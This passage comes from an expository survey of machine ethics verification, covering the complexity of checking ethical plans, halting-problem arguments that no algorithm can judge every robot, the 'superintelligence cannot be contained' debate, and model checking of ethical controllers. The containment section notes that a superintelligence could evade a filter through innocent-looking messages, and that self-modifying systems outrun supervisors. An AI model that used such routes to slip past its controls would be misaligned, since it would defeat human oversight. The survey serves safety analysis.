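Benninger also found that the check can miss a violation because of how engineers describe actions. If an action is "move right from square 1 to square 2", skipping it makes the next action, "move right from square 2 to square 3", impossible. The simulation then skips that action too and may miss a shortened plan that avoids the harm. If the action is "move right", with effects that depend on the player's position, the simulation works as intended. But on a small example, this change increased the time needed to translate the task into the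 planner's internal format from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds. Benninger therefore used the first kind of description in the experiments, even though it can cause the check to miss violations.

### Is deontology cheap?

Deontology is the only one of the six principles with a polynomial-time check. Stenseke reports a similar result from the 2020 journal version by Lindner and his co-authors, in which checking takes linear time for rules about actions and for rules about goals. This fits a common view in machine ethics that following rules takes less computation than predicting consequences.

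The comparison is fair in one respect, since the utilitarian checker is also given its utilities and its problem is still PSPACE-complete. But for deontology, the utilities already determine almost the whole answer. Someone has already decided whether each action is a lie, a theft or a broken promise, so the checker only has to check whether any action in the plan has a negative utility.

Fixed action values also cannot express many ordinary norms. A delivery robot may enter a ward by day but not during quiet hours, so "enter" has no single value. An engineer can split it into "enter by day" and "enter in quiet hours", but the number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of relevant facts. Duties to act are harder to express, because a plan that omits a required delivery may contain no bad action, and giving ε a negative value would forbid all waiting.

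If the controller instead derives each verdict from a set of normative rules, it must query those rules at every step of the plan. Each query takes linear time in defeasible deontic logic but is coNP-complete in input/output logic even when no norms conflict.

Even under deontology, finding a permissible plan is harder than checking one. A robot can delete the bad actions in advance, but planning with the rest is still PSPACE-complete in general.

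Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, reached a different conclusion about deontology. Reynolds defines a satisfaction condition for each of three ethical positions and estimates the time needed to meet it. Deontology and consequentialism fall into equivalent complexity classes, and only hedonism takes less computation. This is compatible with the later result because meeting Reynolds's conditions is a different problem from looking up the value of each action in a finished plan.

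According to Stenseke, a rule-follower can be fast only if it recognises every situation correctly and the response its rule prescribes is right in every situation of that kind. Such an agent can look up the right action in a single step, but the lookup table may be enormous.

How hard it is to recognise a violation depends on the robot's job. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" largely means avoiding collisions, while a classroom robot could harm people in many ways that its designers never listed. The Golden Rule seems to avoid such lists. Once an agent knows how each action would affect it if someone else performed it, finding the actions it would accept from others takes only about *n* × *p* comparisons, where *n* is the number of possible actions and *p* is the number of the agent's preferences.

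For consequentialism, Stenseke first assumes an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan. Choosing the best single action from *n* options then takes *n* questions to the oracle. Choosing the best combination of actions means comparing 2ⁿ − 1 possibilities, and more if the order matters. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 ordered plans.

Without the oracle, the agent must also estimate probabilities. Stenseke describes a trolley problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Its eight variables include whether it is raining, whether the station staff are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. The calculation is easy if the variables form a simple chain, but a chain may leave out real causes.

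Agents that act repeatedly and observe only part of their surroundings face still harder problems. Finding the best policy for them is PSPACE-complete over a limited period and undecidable over an unlimited one. Lindner and his co-authors avoid these difficulties by assuming that every action has a known effect. Without that assumption, the principles about harm would be harder to check too, because they also depend on what would have happened otherwise.

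Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a problem of learning from experience. The agent then needs less calculation when it makes a decision, but it may need a great many examples to learn from, and it can learn the wrong lesson from unrepresentative ones.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) compares ethical theories by how an agent would divide limited resources between considering more people and relationships (breadth) and following the consequences for more steps (depth). In the model, the resources required are α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ, where *b* is the breadth, *H* is the depth, and α, β and *p* are constants. With fixed resources, greater breadth means less depth. By design, the formula leaves out the worst-case difficulty of searching through plans, so it does not replace the completeness results.

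Rules reduce computation in this model by excluding plans before the agent compares them. They reduce it less when the agent considers more people and steps, because each rule must then hold for everyone at every step. With enough people and steps, there may be no plan that satisfies all the rules, as happens under the Asimovian principle in the trolley problems.

Kanwal and colleagues also show that a consequentialist verdict can depend on how many steps ahead the check looks. In their example, a small social network has two extremists, two moderates and a fifth person who connects them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctioning all three scores better over two steps (−0.088 against −0.297), but resentment builds up, and over ten steps sanctioning only the extremists scores better (−0.581 against −0.715). A utilitarian check that stopped after two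 steps would approve the option that is worse over ten.

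## Arguments that no algorithm can judge or verify an ethical robot

The plan checks of Lindner and his co-authors always finish because a plan is a finite list of actions and their model has finitely many states. A robot's control program may have neither limit. Several papers since 2014, most of them about controller verification, argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary robot will behave ethically. Their proofs construct programs designed to defeat the algorithm that checks them, so how much the proofs matter in practice depends on whether anyone has to check such programs.

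### The engineer at the switch tower

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, vary the trolley problem in four steps.

| Situation | Why the agent may fail to do the right thing |
|---|---|
| A trolley is heading for a group of children. The agent can divert it to a track where it would severely injure some workers. | Neither choice is clearly right. |
| The trolley is on a safe track, but a villain stands ready to divert it towards the workers. The agent can stop her only by shooting her, and she is about to change her mind. | Nobody can know in advance what she will decide. |
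| The villain is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted and will not move. | The agent does not know about the rust. |
| The villain, apparently reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch and hands over its source code. The agent must detain her if the software could ever send a trolley towards workers, and release her if it could not. | The agent has all the information, but no algorithm can always work out the answer from it. |

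Neither humans nor robots can resolve the first three situations. In the fourth, one choice is clearly right, the software is deterministic, and the engineer hides nothing.

A robot guard must sometimes fail to judge software correctly. For any program B, the engineer could write software that operates the switch normally while running B in the background, and that sends the next trolley towards the workers if B halts. This software is malicious exactly when B halts, so a robot that judged all such software correctly would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

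The robot can eventually catch every malicious engineer by testing the software on more and more inputs until a trolley goes the wrong way. But if the software is harmless, the tests may never end, and the robot may never learn that it should release the engineer. A robot that releases everyone after a fixed time will sometimes release a malicious engineer.

In a stricter version, the engineer also promises that the software always finishes within a time proportional to the length of its input. This rules out endless loops, but the software can still run the first *n* steps of B on an input of *n* bits and misdirect the trolley only if B stops within them. If B stops after a million steps, the software passes every test on inputs shorter than a million bits and fails on the rest. An input that causes an accident exists exactly when B halts, so the guard's question is still undecidable.

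Englert and colleagues adapt the case to military drones that inspect the autopilots of suspicious vehicles and must use deadly force only if the software is malicious. They worry that governments could cite the theorem to excuse war crimes as unavoidable errors, and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Rare cases and human guards

One objection is that nobody writes switching software like this. Englert and colleagues call their case "admittedly artificial" and accept that such failures may be rare. But they add that "rare" is hard to define for infinitely many programs, because the proportion of difficult ones depends on how we encode programs as strings.

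Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studied the question by simulating 2.2 million random programs, as well as programs written to contradict their checker. The results suggest that programs are hard to check when an adversary writes them, but not typically. That is reassuring about software from honest engineers, but the robot guard faces a suspected saboteur, who can choose the program.

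A saboteur would not need a complicated program. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026. Tests of up to a million steps reveal nothing wrong with it.

Another objection is that a human guard would face the same limit. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about what humans can do. If a human guard checks code by a fixed procedure, a computer could follow it too, so the theorem applies to both. Whether human insight can go beyond every algorithm is a separate philosophical question, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a human guard would do better.

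*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues more broadly from the halting problem that artificial agents cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. This is true only in that no single method can predict the outcome of every algorithm.

### Rice's theorem and robots that never stop

The switch-tower argument concerns a single forbidden action, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 covers almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. "Never outputs a lethal dose" is such a property. The theorem does not cover "is at most 100 lines long", which is a property of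 the program's text that a computer can check by counting the lines.

The proof starts with a program that runs forever without any output, and so never outputs a lethal dose. Let G be a program that does output one. For any program T, we can build a new program that first runs T and then behaves like G. The new program outputs a lethal dose exactly when T halts, so an algorithm that could always detect lethal doses would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any other property in which G differs from the silent program.

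Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) explain in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* that Rice's theorem does not apply directly to robots. The theorem concerns programs that receive one input and then either produce an output or run forever. A robot's program keeps receiving new inputs and must respond to each in finite time. "First run program T, then behave like program G" is not a valid robot program, because the robot would never act if T ran forever. A checker for robots only has to judge valid robot programs, so it might be possible even though a checker for all programs is not.

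To show that it cannot, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann model a robot's program as an endless cycle with three parts:

- *Sense*: the robot updates its information about itself, its surroundings and nearby robots.
- *Plan*: it selects one or more blocks of commands and computes what to do.
- *Act*: it carries out the result.

An observer can read a robot's program and watch the robot for any finite time. The observer wants to know whether the robot's actions will always have some property, such as being legal or following a code of ethics. Here a property is non-trivial if some program always satisfies it but would sometimes violate it if certain other actions replaced the program's own during a run.

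Suppose the delivery robot never enters a ward in quiet hours under one program, but sometimes does under an alternative set of actions. A combined program starts with the compliant actions. In every cycle, it also runs another 100 steps of an unrelated program T and stores the intermediate result. If T ever halts, the robot switches to the alternative actions. Every cycle ends in finite time, so the combined program is valid. The robot always complies if and only if T never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every T whether it halts.

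This proof needs unlimited memory, because T may have to store more and more data. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann acknowledge that real robots have limited memory.

### A robot that consults its judge

Their second result does not depend on unlimited memory or the halting problem. The observer now judges one interaction at a time, deciding whether the message one robot is about to send another is acceptable. The observer knows both robots' programs and current data, and uses a deterministic judge that always answers "yes" or "no". The judge could be an algorithm or an *oracle*, an imaginary device that gives answers by unknown means.

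Suppose a robot stands at a junction in a hospital corridor. The way left is clear, and a patient is lying on the floor to the right. Telling the robot to go left is ethical, and telling it to go right is not. A second robot approaches, running a program A with these steps:

1. Read the program B and the current state of the robot at the junction.
2. If B is no longer than A, ask the judge: "If a robot running B sent a message to this robot now, would the message be ethical?"
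3. If the judge answers "yes", send "go right".
4. If the judge answers "no", send "go left".

Suppose the robot at the junction also runs A. The question in step 2 is then about the message the second robot is about to send. If the judge answers "yes", the robot sends the unethical message. If the judge answers "no", it sends the ethical one. The judge is wrong in both cases, so no judge can be right about every robot.

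The argument relies on several assumptions:

- Robots can consult the judge themselves. If they have limited memory, the judge must be small enough to run on them.
- A robot can read the program, state and situation of any robot that it addresses in this way.
- The judge is deterministic and may not answer "I don't know".
- In certain exceptional situations, the message depends only on the sender's program and on data about the recipient. Otherwise, the judge's answer about "a robot running B" might not apply to this particular robot.
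- In at least one such situation, one message is acceptable and another is not, whoever sends them.
- Programmers can combine parts of valid programs into new valid programs, and some robot will run the result.

The conclusion depends most heavily on the first assumption. Every valid robot program computes its next message in finite time, so an outside observer can run a copy of the program on the same data and look at the message. If the observer can tell whether a given message is ethical, this method is always correct. It does not work as the judge inside program A, because the judge would have to run A, which would call the judge again, in an endless loop. The robot would never send anything, so A would not be a valid program. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect judge that the robots can use, but not one that only the observer can use. The same limit applies to the claim about oracles.

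A hospital can also check each message after the robot computes it and before it goes out, instead of predicting it. The robot then has no earlier verdict to contradict. This filter can block individual messages but does not show that the robot will always have an acceptable one to send.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann agree that one might have suspected all along that nobody can verify a person's behaviour in all circumstances. But they argue that robots, unlike people, are products, and that buyers should be able to verify what the makers promise.

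They recommend choosing ethical rules that leave no room for rival opinions, such as a rule that always gives priority to a vehicle's passengers. The theorem still applies, because some messages would comply with such a rule and others would break it. They also suggest limiting which programs robots may run, which can work because it can exclude program A.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same type of argument to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. It divides containment into two tasks. A procedure called Harm decides whether a program R would harm humans when run on an input D, which represents the state of the world. A procedure called Control then allows R to run on D if and only if it would do no harm.

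The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary program T and then executes an explicit command to harm humans. This program does harm exactly when T halts, so an algorithm that could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this theorem to a single superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can simulate any program and that its input can contain any program. Whether this machine will do harm on a given input is then undecidable too. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that we may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

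The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so even an AI that surpassed humans at all their routine tasks would not need this ability. A person with pencil and paper can also, in principle, carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate.

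Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that restricted programs would be useless against problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which require general programming languages, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. But a machine can use a general programming language without running every program that language can express, so their argument does not fully answer CSER.

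Their definition of containment is also very demanding, because Control must allow every harmless run. A controller that blocks all harmful runs and some harmless ones would not meet this definition but would still protect people. If harm always required an explicit command, a filter could block that command, whatever the machine computed beforehand, but harm in the real world is harder to recognise. A superintelligence might persuade a person to do something dangerous through messages that each look innocent, and the filter would have to predict the effects of those messages.

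Similar arguments continue to appear. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) builds on the containment paper and examines when it is logically possible to prove that an arbitrary machine has a given trait. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) combines Turing's work with Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. The same replies apply wherever a conclusion about a particular system rests only on a theorem about all systems.

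### Finite memory

All real robots have finite memory, so a checker can in principle go through every state of a robot's controller. Verifying the controller is therefore decidable, and the undecidability results that rely on unlimited memory do not apply.

Verifying a finite computer is still difficult in practice, mainly because of the time it takes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that it would require a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to verify it. This exaggerates the memory required. The step counter only doubles it in the case without inputs, and by Savitch's theorem, memory on the order of *n*² bits is enough in the case with inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ states instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but checking 2⁸⁰ states at a billion per second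 would still take about 38 million years.

Verification is also hard for neural networks that always finish after a fixed number of operations. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal's proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward network has a given non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs. It also cites Yao's result that, in some settings, checking a policy against a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete.

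Pérez-Acle proves a similar limit for rules that cover only a program's first *T* steps. A checker can always decide whether a program complies with such a rule by running it for *T* steps, but no checker that is always correct can be much faster on every program. If one were, a program could run the checker on itself, wait for the verdict and use its remaining steps to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. This argument is a time-limited version of the self-defeating robot.

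### Proving one program at a time

Another reply is that engineers rarely need to verify arbitrary programs. CSER compares Rice's theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, though people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is entirely predictable. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

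Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard verification is, and the example also illustrates this reply. A *busy beaver* is a halting Turing machine that leaves at least as many symbols on its tape as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. When the containment paper appeared, researchers had still not managed to analyze about 40 machines with only five states, but an online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

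A hospital can require such proofs from its suppliers and install only programs whose proofs pass a check. Finding a proof may take months, but a computer can check each step. Englert and colleagues recommend such a rule for intelligent machines in general. Producers would have to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

This rule also solves much of the problem at the switch tower. An engineer can usually structure ordinary switching software so that a proof is possible, and the railway can reject any software without one. If the specification and the proof checker are correct, the railway never installs malicious software. The rule does not tell the guard whether to detain an engineer who has no proof, because her software may still be harmless. The rule works because rejecting harmless software is much less serious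 than imprisoning an innocent person.

A rulebook can require every program it admits to come with finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle shows that if such a rulebook is *n* bits long and never admits an unsafe program, it also excludes some safe program of roughly *n* bits. A longer rulebook can admit that program, but it will exclude another.

A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program, however. Pérez-Acle suggests identifying the programs it must admit and those it must refuse, then finding a checkable list that contains all of the former and none of the latter. The gatekeeper may admit or refuse any other program. For example, a hospital could require its gatekeeper to admit a few standard delivery controllers and refuse all unsafe ones. The hospital would lose little if the gatekeeper also refused safe controllers that nobody needs.

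Duties are harder to certify than prohibitions. Watching a program will eventually reveal any violation of a rule never to open a safe. But watching can neither confirm nor refute compliance with a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer, because an unanswered customer may still get one later, and the next customer may never get one, however many others have. The delivery robot's duty to bring urgent blood to a ward has the same problem if there is no deadline. With a deadline, a failure becomes visible when the time runs out, as in the clinical-trial model.

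The impossibility theorems still hold after this reply, but only for methods that must accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. They do not show that a particular ethical robot cannot be verified, or that a hospital cannot insist on verified robots.

### Machines that halt by design

Melo and colleagues assume that designers have defined a *judge function*, which takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether the judge function would accept all its outputs. To meet the proof requirement, Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that have the desired property and combining them only through operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

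The paper's main example is a neural network. Each layer performs a fixed number of calculations, so a finite stack of layers always halts. Ethical properties are harder to preserve than halting when components are combined. A component that gives a patient one safe dose of a painkiller complies with a rule against overdoses, but running it five times may not. Designers would have to find operations that preserve compliance with each of their rules, and the paper does not give any for ethical rules.

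Melo and colleagues also describe an easier method, which runs the judge function on every output and replaces any unacceptable one with a default that the judge accepts. This works for any system that always halts, even if nobody understands how it reaches its outputs. In a rule-based ethical controller, the judge function would answer the rule query, much as the theorem prover does in the Pac-Man supervisor.

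The filter shares the supervisor's weaknesses. It checks only one output at a time, and it works only if every situation has an acceptable output, which Melo and colleagues assume. It also does not help designers define the judge function, a task Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty in practice.

Software agents present a further problem. A language model that stops after every answer can still run forever if a program keeps calling it in a loop. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that ends the process after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function

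*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that grows with time *t* until it exceeds every possible reward. The counter guarantees that the agent stops. The utility function does so only if the agent really acts to maximise it, and whether AI systems pursue the objectives their designers specify is the very question the paper set out to address.

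They claim that guaranteed halting also makes other properties of a system decidable. This is correct if the inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, because a checker can then test all 2ᴸ of them, or if one step limit applies to all inputs, because the program can then read only a limited amount of data. But halting on every input is not enough. The software in the stricter switch-tower case always halts, in time proportional to the length of its input, and it is still undecidable whether some input causes an accident. The global counter avoids this problem because its limit does not grow with the input.

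Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, raises a different objection to Melo and colleagues. Designing a system to be finite and to halt makes questions about that system decidable, but not questions about all finite systems at once. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide which first-order formulas are true in every finite structure. The proof uses a formula that describes a complete run of a Turing machine as a grid of times and tape cells. Some finite grid fits the description if and only if the machine halts.

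For a hospital, this means that a computer can check first-order safety conditions on any one finite floor plan, but no algorithm can decide for every such condition whether it holds on all finite floor plans. This limit has little effect on a hospital with one building, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that it is important for an AI that rewrites its own program, since its next version could be any of infinitely many finite systems. No algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. A second AI supervising the first would not help, because it would have to be equally general and would need its own supervisor.

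This objection holds against any attempt to predict what an arbitrary self-modifying system will become. It does not rule out a system that installs a new version only after a fixed program has checked a proof that the version is safe. A proof checker can be small and simple even if the system that writes the proofs is not, so the checker does not need an endless series of supervisors. Gumbau Mezquita includes proof-carrying code, which requires software to come with such a proof, among the available containment strategies, but argues that every such strategy sacrifices generality, speed or exactness. A system under this restriction would have to give up safe improvements that it could not prove safe. That would matter little for a delivery robot whose software changes a few times a year.

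## Model checking of robots with ethical rules

Although no algorithm can verify every possible controller, a model checker can automatically verify one with finitely many states. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied this method to a program that controls an unmanned aircraft and ranks its plans by the ethical principles they would violate. They proved that the program always chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

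### An aircraft without a good option

The program is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer supplies plans, each with a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. In each cycle the agent reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, selects a plan that applies and carries out the next step.

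Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built the first version in 2013 and described it in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans, which follow the Rules of the Air, are ethical. Ethical reasoning begins only when no ordinary plan applies or those that apply have failed. The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the principles it might violate.

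In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The numbers show how serious each violation is.

| Plan | Possible violations |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft (1), collision with the runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft (1), collision with a member of staff (3) |
| Continue | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes an agent that compares two plans by ignoring the violations they share and looking at the most serious one left on each side. If these are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. In one example, turning left and turning right both risk damage to the aircraft, so the agent compares the remaining risks, which are to the lights (severity 2) on the left and to a member of staff (severity 3) on the right. The aircraft therefore turns left. The ranking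 does not account for the scale of a violation, so hitting one person counts the same as hitting fifty.

In another scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three plans:

- Turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (2).
- Return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (4).
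- Make an emergency landing, which risks the same collision (4), a collision with something on the ground (3) and a breach of the rule about flying below 500 feet (2).

The agent turns left and, when that fails too, returns to base.

The researchers let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so the checker covered every order in which plans could succeed or fail. They checked one property for each of the four principles: if the chosen plan violates that principle, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

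These four properties do not quite establish that the agent makes the best choice. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent picks the emergency landing. The only other plan, returning to base, also risks a collision with an aircraft, so all four properties hold even though returning to base is better. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can rule out such cases.

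For the 2016 article, the researchers varied the inputs in three ways. They gave the agent anonymous plans with every combination of violations, varied which of a fixed set of plans were available, and varied which plans succeeded. By varying the available plans, they confirmed, for example, that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available.

### How a model checker proves a property

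A model checker proves that a statement is always true by testing it in every state the system can reach. It treats these states as the nodes of a graph.

Engineers usually write properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as □ ("at every moment from now on") and ◇ ("at some moment from now on") to propositional logic. The formula □(request → ◇deliver) means that the robot eventually answers every request for blood. No single state can violate this property, so the checker needs a more general method:

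1. It negates the property.
2. It builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run state by state and accepts exactly the runs that violate the property.
3. It combines the automaton with the system, so that each node of the new graph pairs a state of one with a state of the other.
4. It searches for a reachable loop that passes through an accepting state of the automaton. Such a loop describes an endless run that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds for every run.

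In a finite model, a robot that leaves a request unanswered forever must eventually return to an earlier state, so the failure appears as a loop.

Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that model checking for LTL is PSPACE-complete. In the same year, Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli gave an algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the state graph and exponential only in the length of the formula. Engineers mostly check short formulas, so the size of the graph is usually the main problem.

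That size grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as *state explosion*. Suppose a delivery robot can be in 20 rooms, has five battery levels and either carries blood or does not, which gives 200 combinations. The time of day (quiet hours or not) and the needs of ten wards multiply that by 2¹¹, to 409,600 states. A second robot multiplies the total by 200, to about 82 million, and a third brings it to about 16 billion.

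### A robot that protects a "human"

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) verifies part of a real robot's software. The experiments used two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One played a human who did not know that one of the two objects in the arena was dangerous. The other had an extra layer of software that simulated the possible tasks about once a second and chose between them by Asimov's laws. If the simulation showed the human heading for danger, the layer added three points where the robot could block the human's path.

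| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous object, and the human stood still | Went to the safe object |
| The human ordered it to the dangerous object | Went to the dangerous object |
| The human walked towards the dangerous object | Blocked the human's path, then went to the safe object, its own goal |
| The human did so after ordering the robot there too | Blocked the human's path, then obeyed the order |

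Each result comes from one run, which the researchers describe as representative. The simulation's travel times were inaccurate, so the robot reached the human from the side instead of waiting on the path, but it still stopped the human in time.

The decision module compares tasks first by danger to the human, then by obedience, then by danger to the robot. A difference counts only if it exceeds a set threshold. If two tasks are still tied, the module chooses the one with the shorter walk when the human is close to danger, and otherwise the one that lets the robot wait longer at the interception point.

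A tool converted the module's Python code into a model. The checker ran the model, gave it one set of inputs, and then backtracked to try the others. It tested three properties, which state that whenever the robot has chosen task 1:

- task 2 would not have been safer for the human;
- if task 2 would have obeyed an order better, it would have put the human in more danger;
- if task 2 would have been safer for the robot, it would have put the human in more danger or obeyed an order less well.

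The formulas printed for the first and third properties do not match the paper's explanation of them, which is the version given here.

With two tasks, the number of possible inputs is small. Each of the three ethical comparisons can favour task 1, task 2 or neither, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations. Walking distance and waiting time each favour one task or the other, so a pair of tasks has at most 27 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. The human is either close to danger or not, which doubles the maximum to 216. Three tasks form three pairs, so the maximum rises to 2 × 108³, or about 2.5 million.

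| | Two tasks | Three tasks, any inputs | Three tasks, consistent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input combinations, at most | 216 | 2,519,424 | 493,848 |
| States explored | 1,192 | Unfinished | 1,708,076 |
| Time per property | 43–52 seconds | Stopped after a week | 64–76 hours |

For the last column, Bremner and colleagues assumed that comparisons are transitive, so if task 1 is safer than task 2 and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 1 is safer than task 3. Only 19 of the 27 possible results for an ethical comparison meet this condition, as do 6 of the 8 for walking distance or waiting time.

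The assumption also affects what the checker can prove. All three properties restrict which task the robot may choose, so a robot that never chose anything would satisfy them. The researchers therefore added a fourth property, that the robot eventually chooses a task. Without the assumption, the checker quickly found a counterexample in which the comparisons run in a circle, so no task is best. The checker verified the property under the assumption after about three days. The researchers suggest monitoring the robot in use so that it can react if its inputs break the assumption.

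They consider three tasks enough because the layer adds three interception points when the human is in danger. But in the rescue experiments the robot chose among five tasks: the two objects and the three interception points. Five tasks form ten pairs and allow up to 4 × 10²⁰ combinations of unrestricted inputs.

A short argument shows that the three properties hold for any number of tasks. The module chooses a task only if it beats every other task in a comparison that ranks danger to the human first, so no rejected task can be safer for the human, apart from differences that the thresholds ignore. The other two properties follow in the same way. However, this argument covers only the algorithm, while the checker examined a model extracted from the code and so could also have caught some programming mistakes.

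### What the proofs leave out

In both systems, the proofs verify the agent's choice but not the inputs it is based on. In workshop slides, Fisher writes that verifying the agent covers "what it tries to do and why", as opposed to what the system does. If a sensor misses the member of staff beside the runway, or the planner fails to label turning right as a danger to people, the aircraft can hit someone without violating any verified property. The 2013 prototype had no real planner, so the researchers wrote the plans and labels by hand for each scenario.

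The ranks can be wrong too. The program printed in the 2013 paper reverses the ranks for the brake failure, so damage to the aircraft counts as the most serious violation and a collision with a manned aircraft as the least. The paper's text makes clear that this is a slip. An aircraft that used the printed ranks would continue towards the manned aircraft, and a checker would still confirm that it had followed its ranking.

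Dennis gives an example in which every rule looks reasonable. A smart home follows the principle of double effect, which forbids it to use a harm as a means. Its designers rate people leaving the house as slightly bad (−1) and people being safe as very good (10). In a fire, people become safe only by leaving, so leaving counts as a harm used as a means, and the home does not evacuate them. A proof that the home applies the principle correctly would not reveal this problem.

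Dennis therefore recommends two further kinds of check. Sanity checks test whether the system respects overriding safety concerns and the law, whatever its ethical theory implies. Scenario checks test whether it makes the expected choice in specific cases. The check "If there is a fire, the home tries to evacuate" would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought to include it.

Models of the surroundings are another source of error. Bremner and colleagues report that in earlier work on a similar robot, a model based on a 5 × 5 grid gave probabilities very different from those found in the experiments.

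### Obligations of self-driving cars

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) check whether the values in a model of a car give the car the obligations it should have. They use Horty's logic of agents who "see to it that" something happens, in which an agent ought to ensure whatever all its undominated actions guarantee. LTL is not suited to this because if "the car ought to change lanes" meant that it changes lanes in every run, the car could never violate the obligation.

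Suppose a car is behind a slow truck, and the model gives every possible future a value. For simplicity, the model treats other drivers as part of the surroundings.

| Action | Worst future | Best future |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 | 3 |
| Brake | 4 | 6 |
| Change lanes | 2 | 9 |

Braking dominates keeping speed, because even the worst future of braking is better than the best future of keeping speed. Neither braking nor changing lanes dominates the other. If both avoid the truck in every future, the car ought to avoid the truck. It is not obliged to stay in its lane, because changing lanes is also undominated.

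Checking such an obligation requires finding the undominated actions and then testing whether each guarantees the required outcome. For many ways of valuing futures, such as a sum that gives later events less weight, standard graph algorithms quickly find the best and worst futures. The second step is ordinary model checking, so the whole problem is at least as hard as LTL model checking. For example, a car with only one available action ought to ensure exactly what is true in all its futures.

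Shea-Blymyer and Abbas developed the first model-checking algorithm for this logic and ran it on a highway-driving controller from earlier research. A positive result means that the car has a given obligation, not that it will fulfil it. Engineers can then build the obligation into the controller's objective. The researchers compare this with reward shaping, in which engineers adjust the rewards that guide a learning agent.

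Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also used the logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel proposed for self-driving cars. The rules forbid aggressive driving but permit assertive driving. The two researchers showed that a car can follow these rules and still facilitate an accident. Proving that the car complied would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the rules.

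### Proofs written by AI

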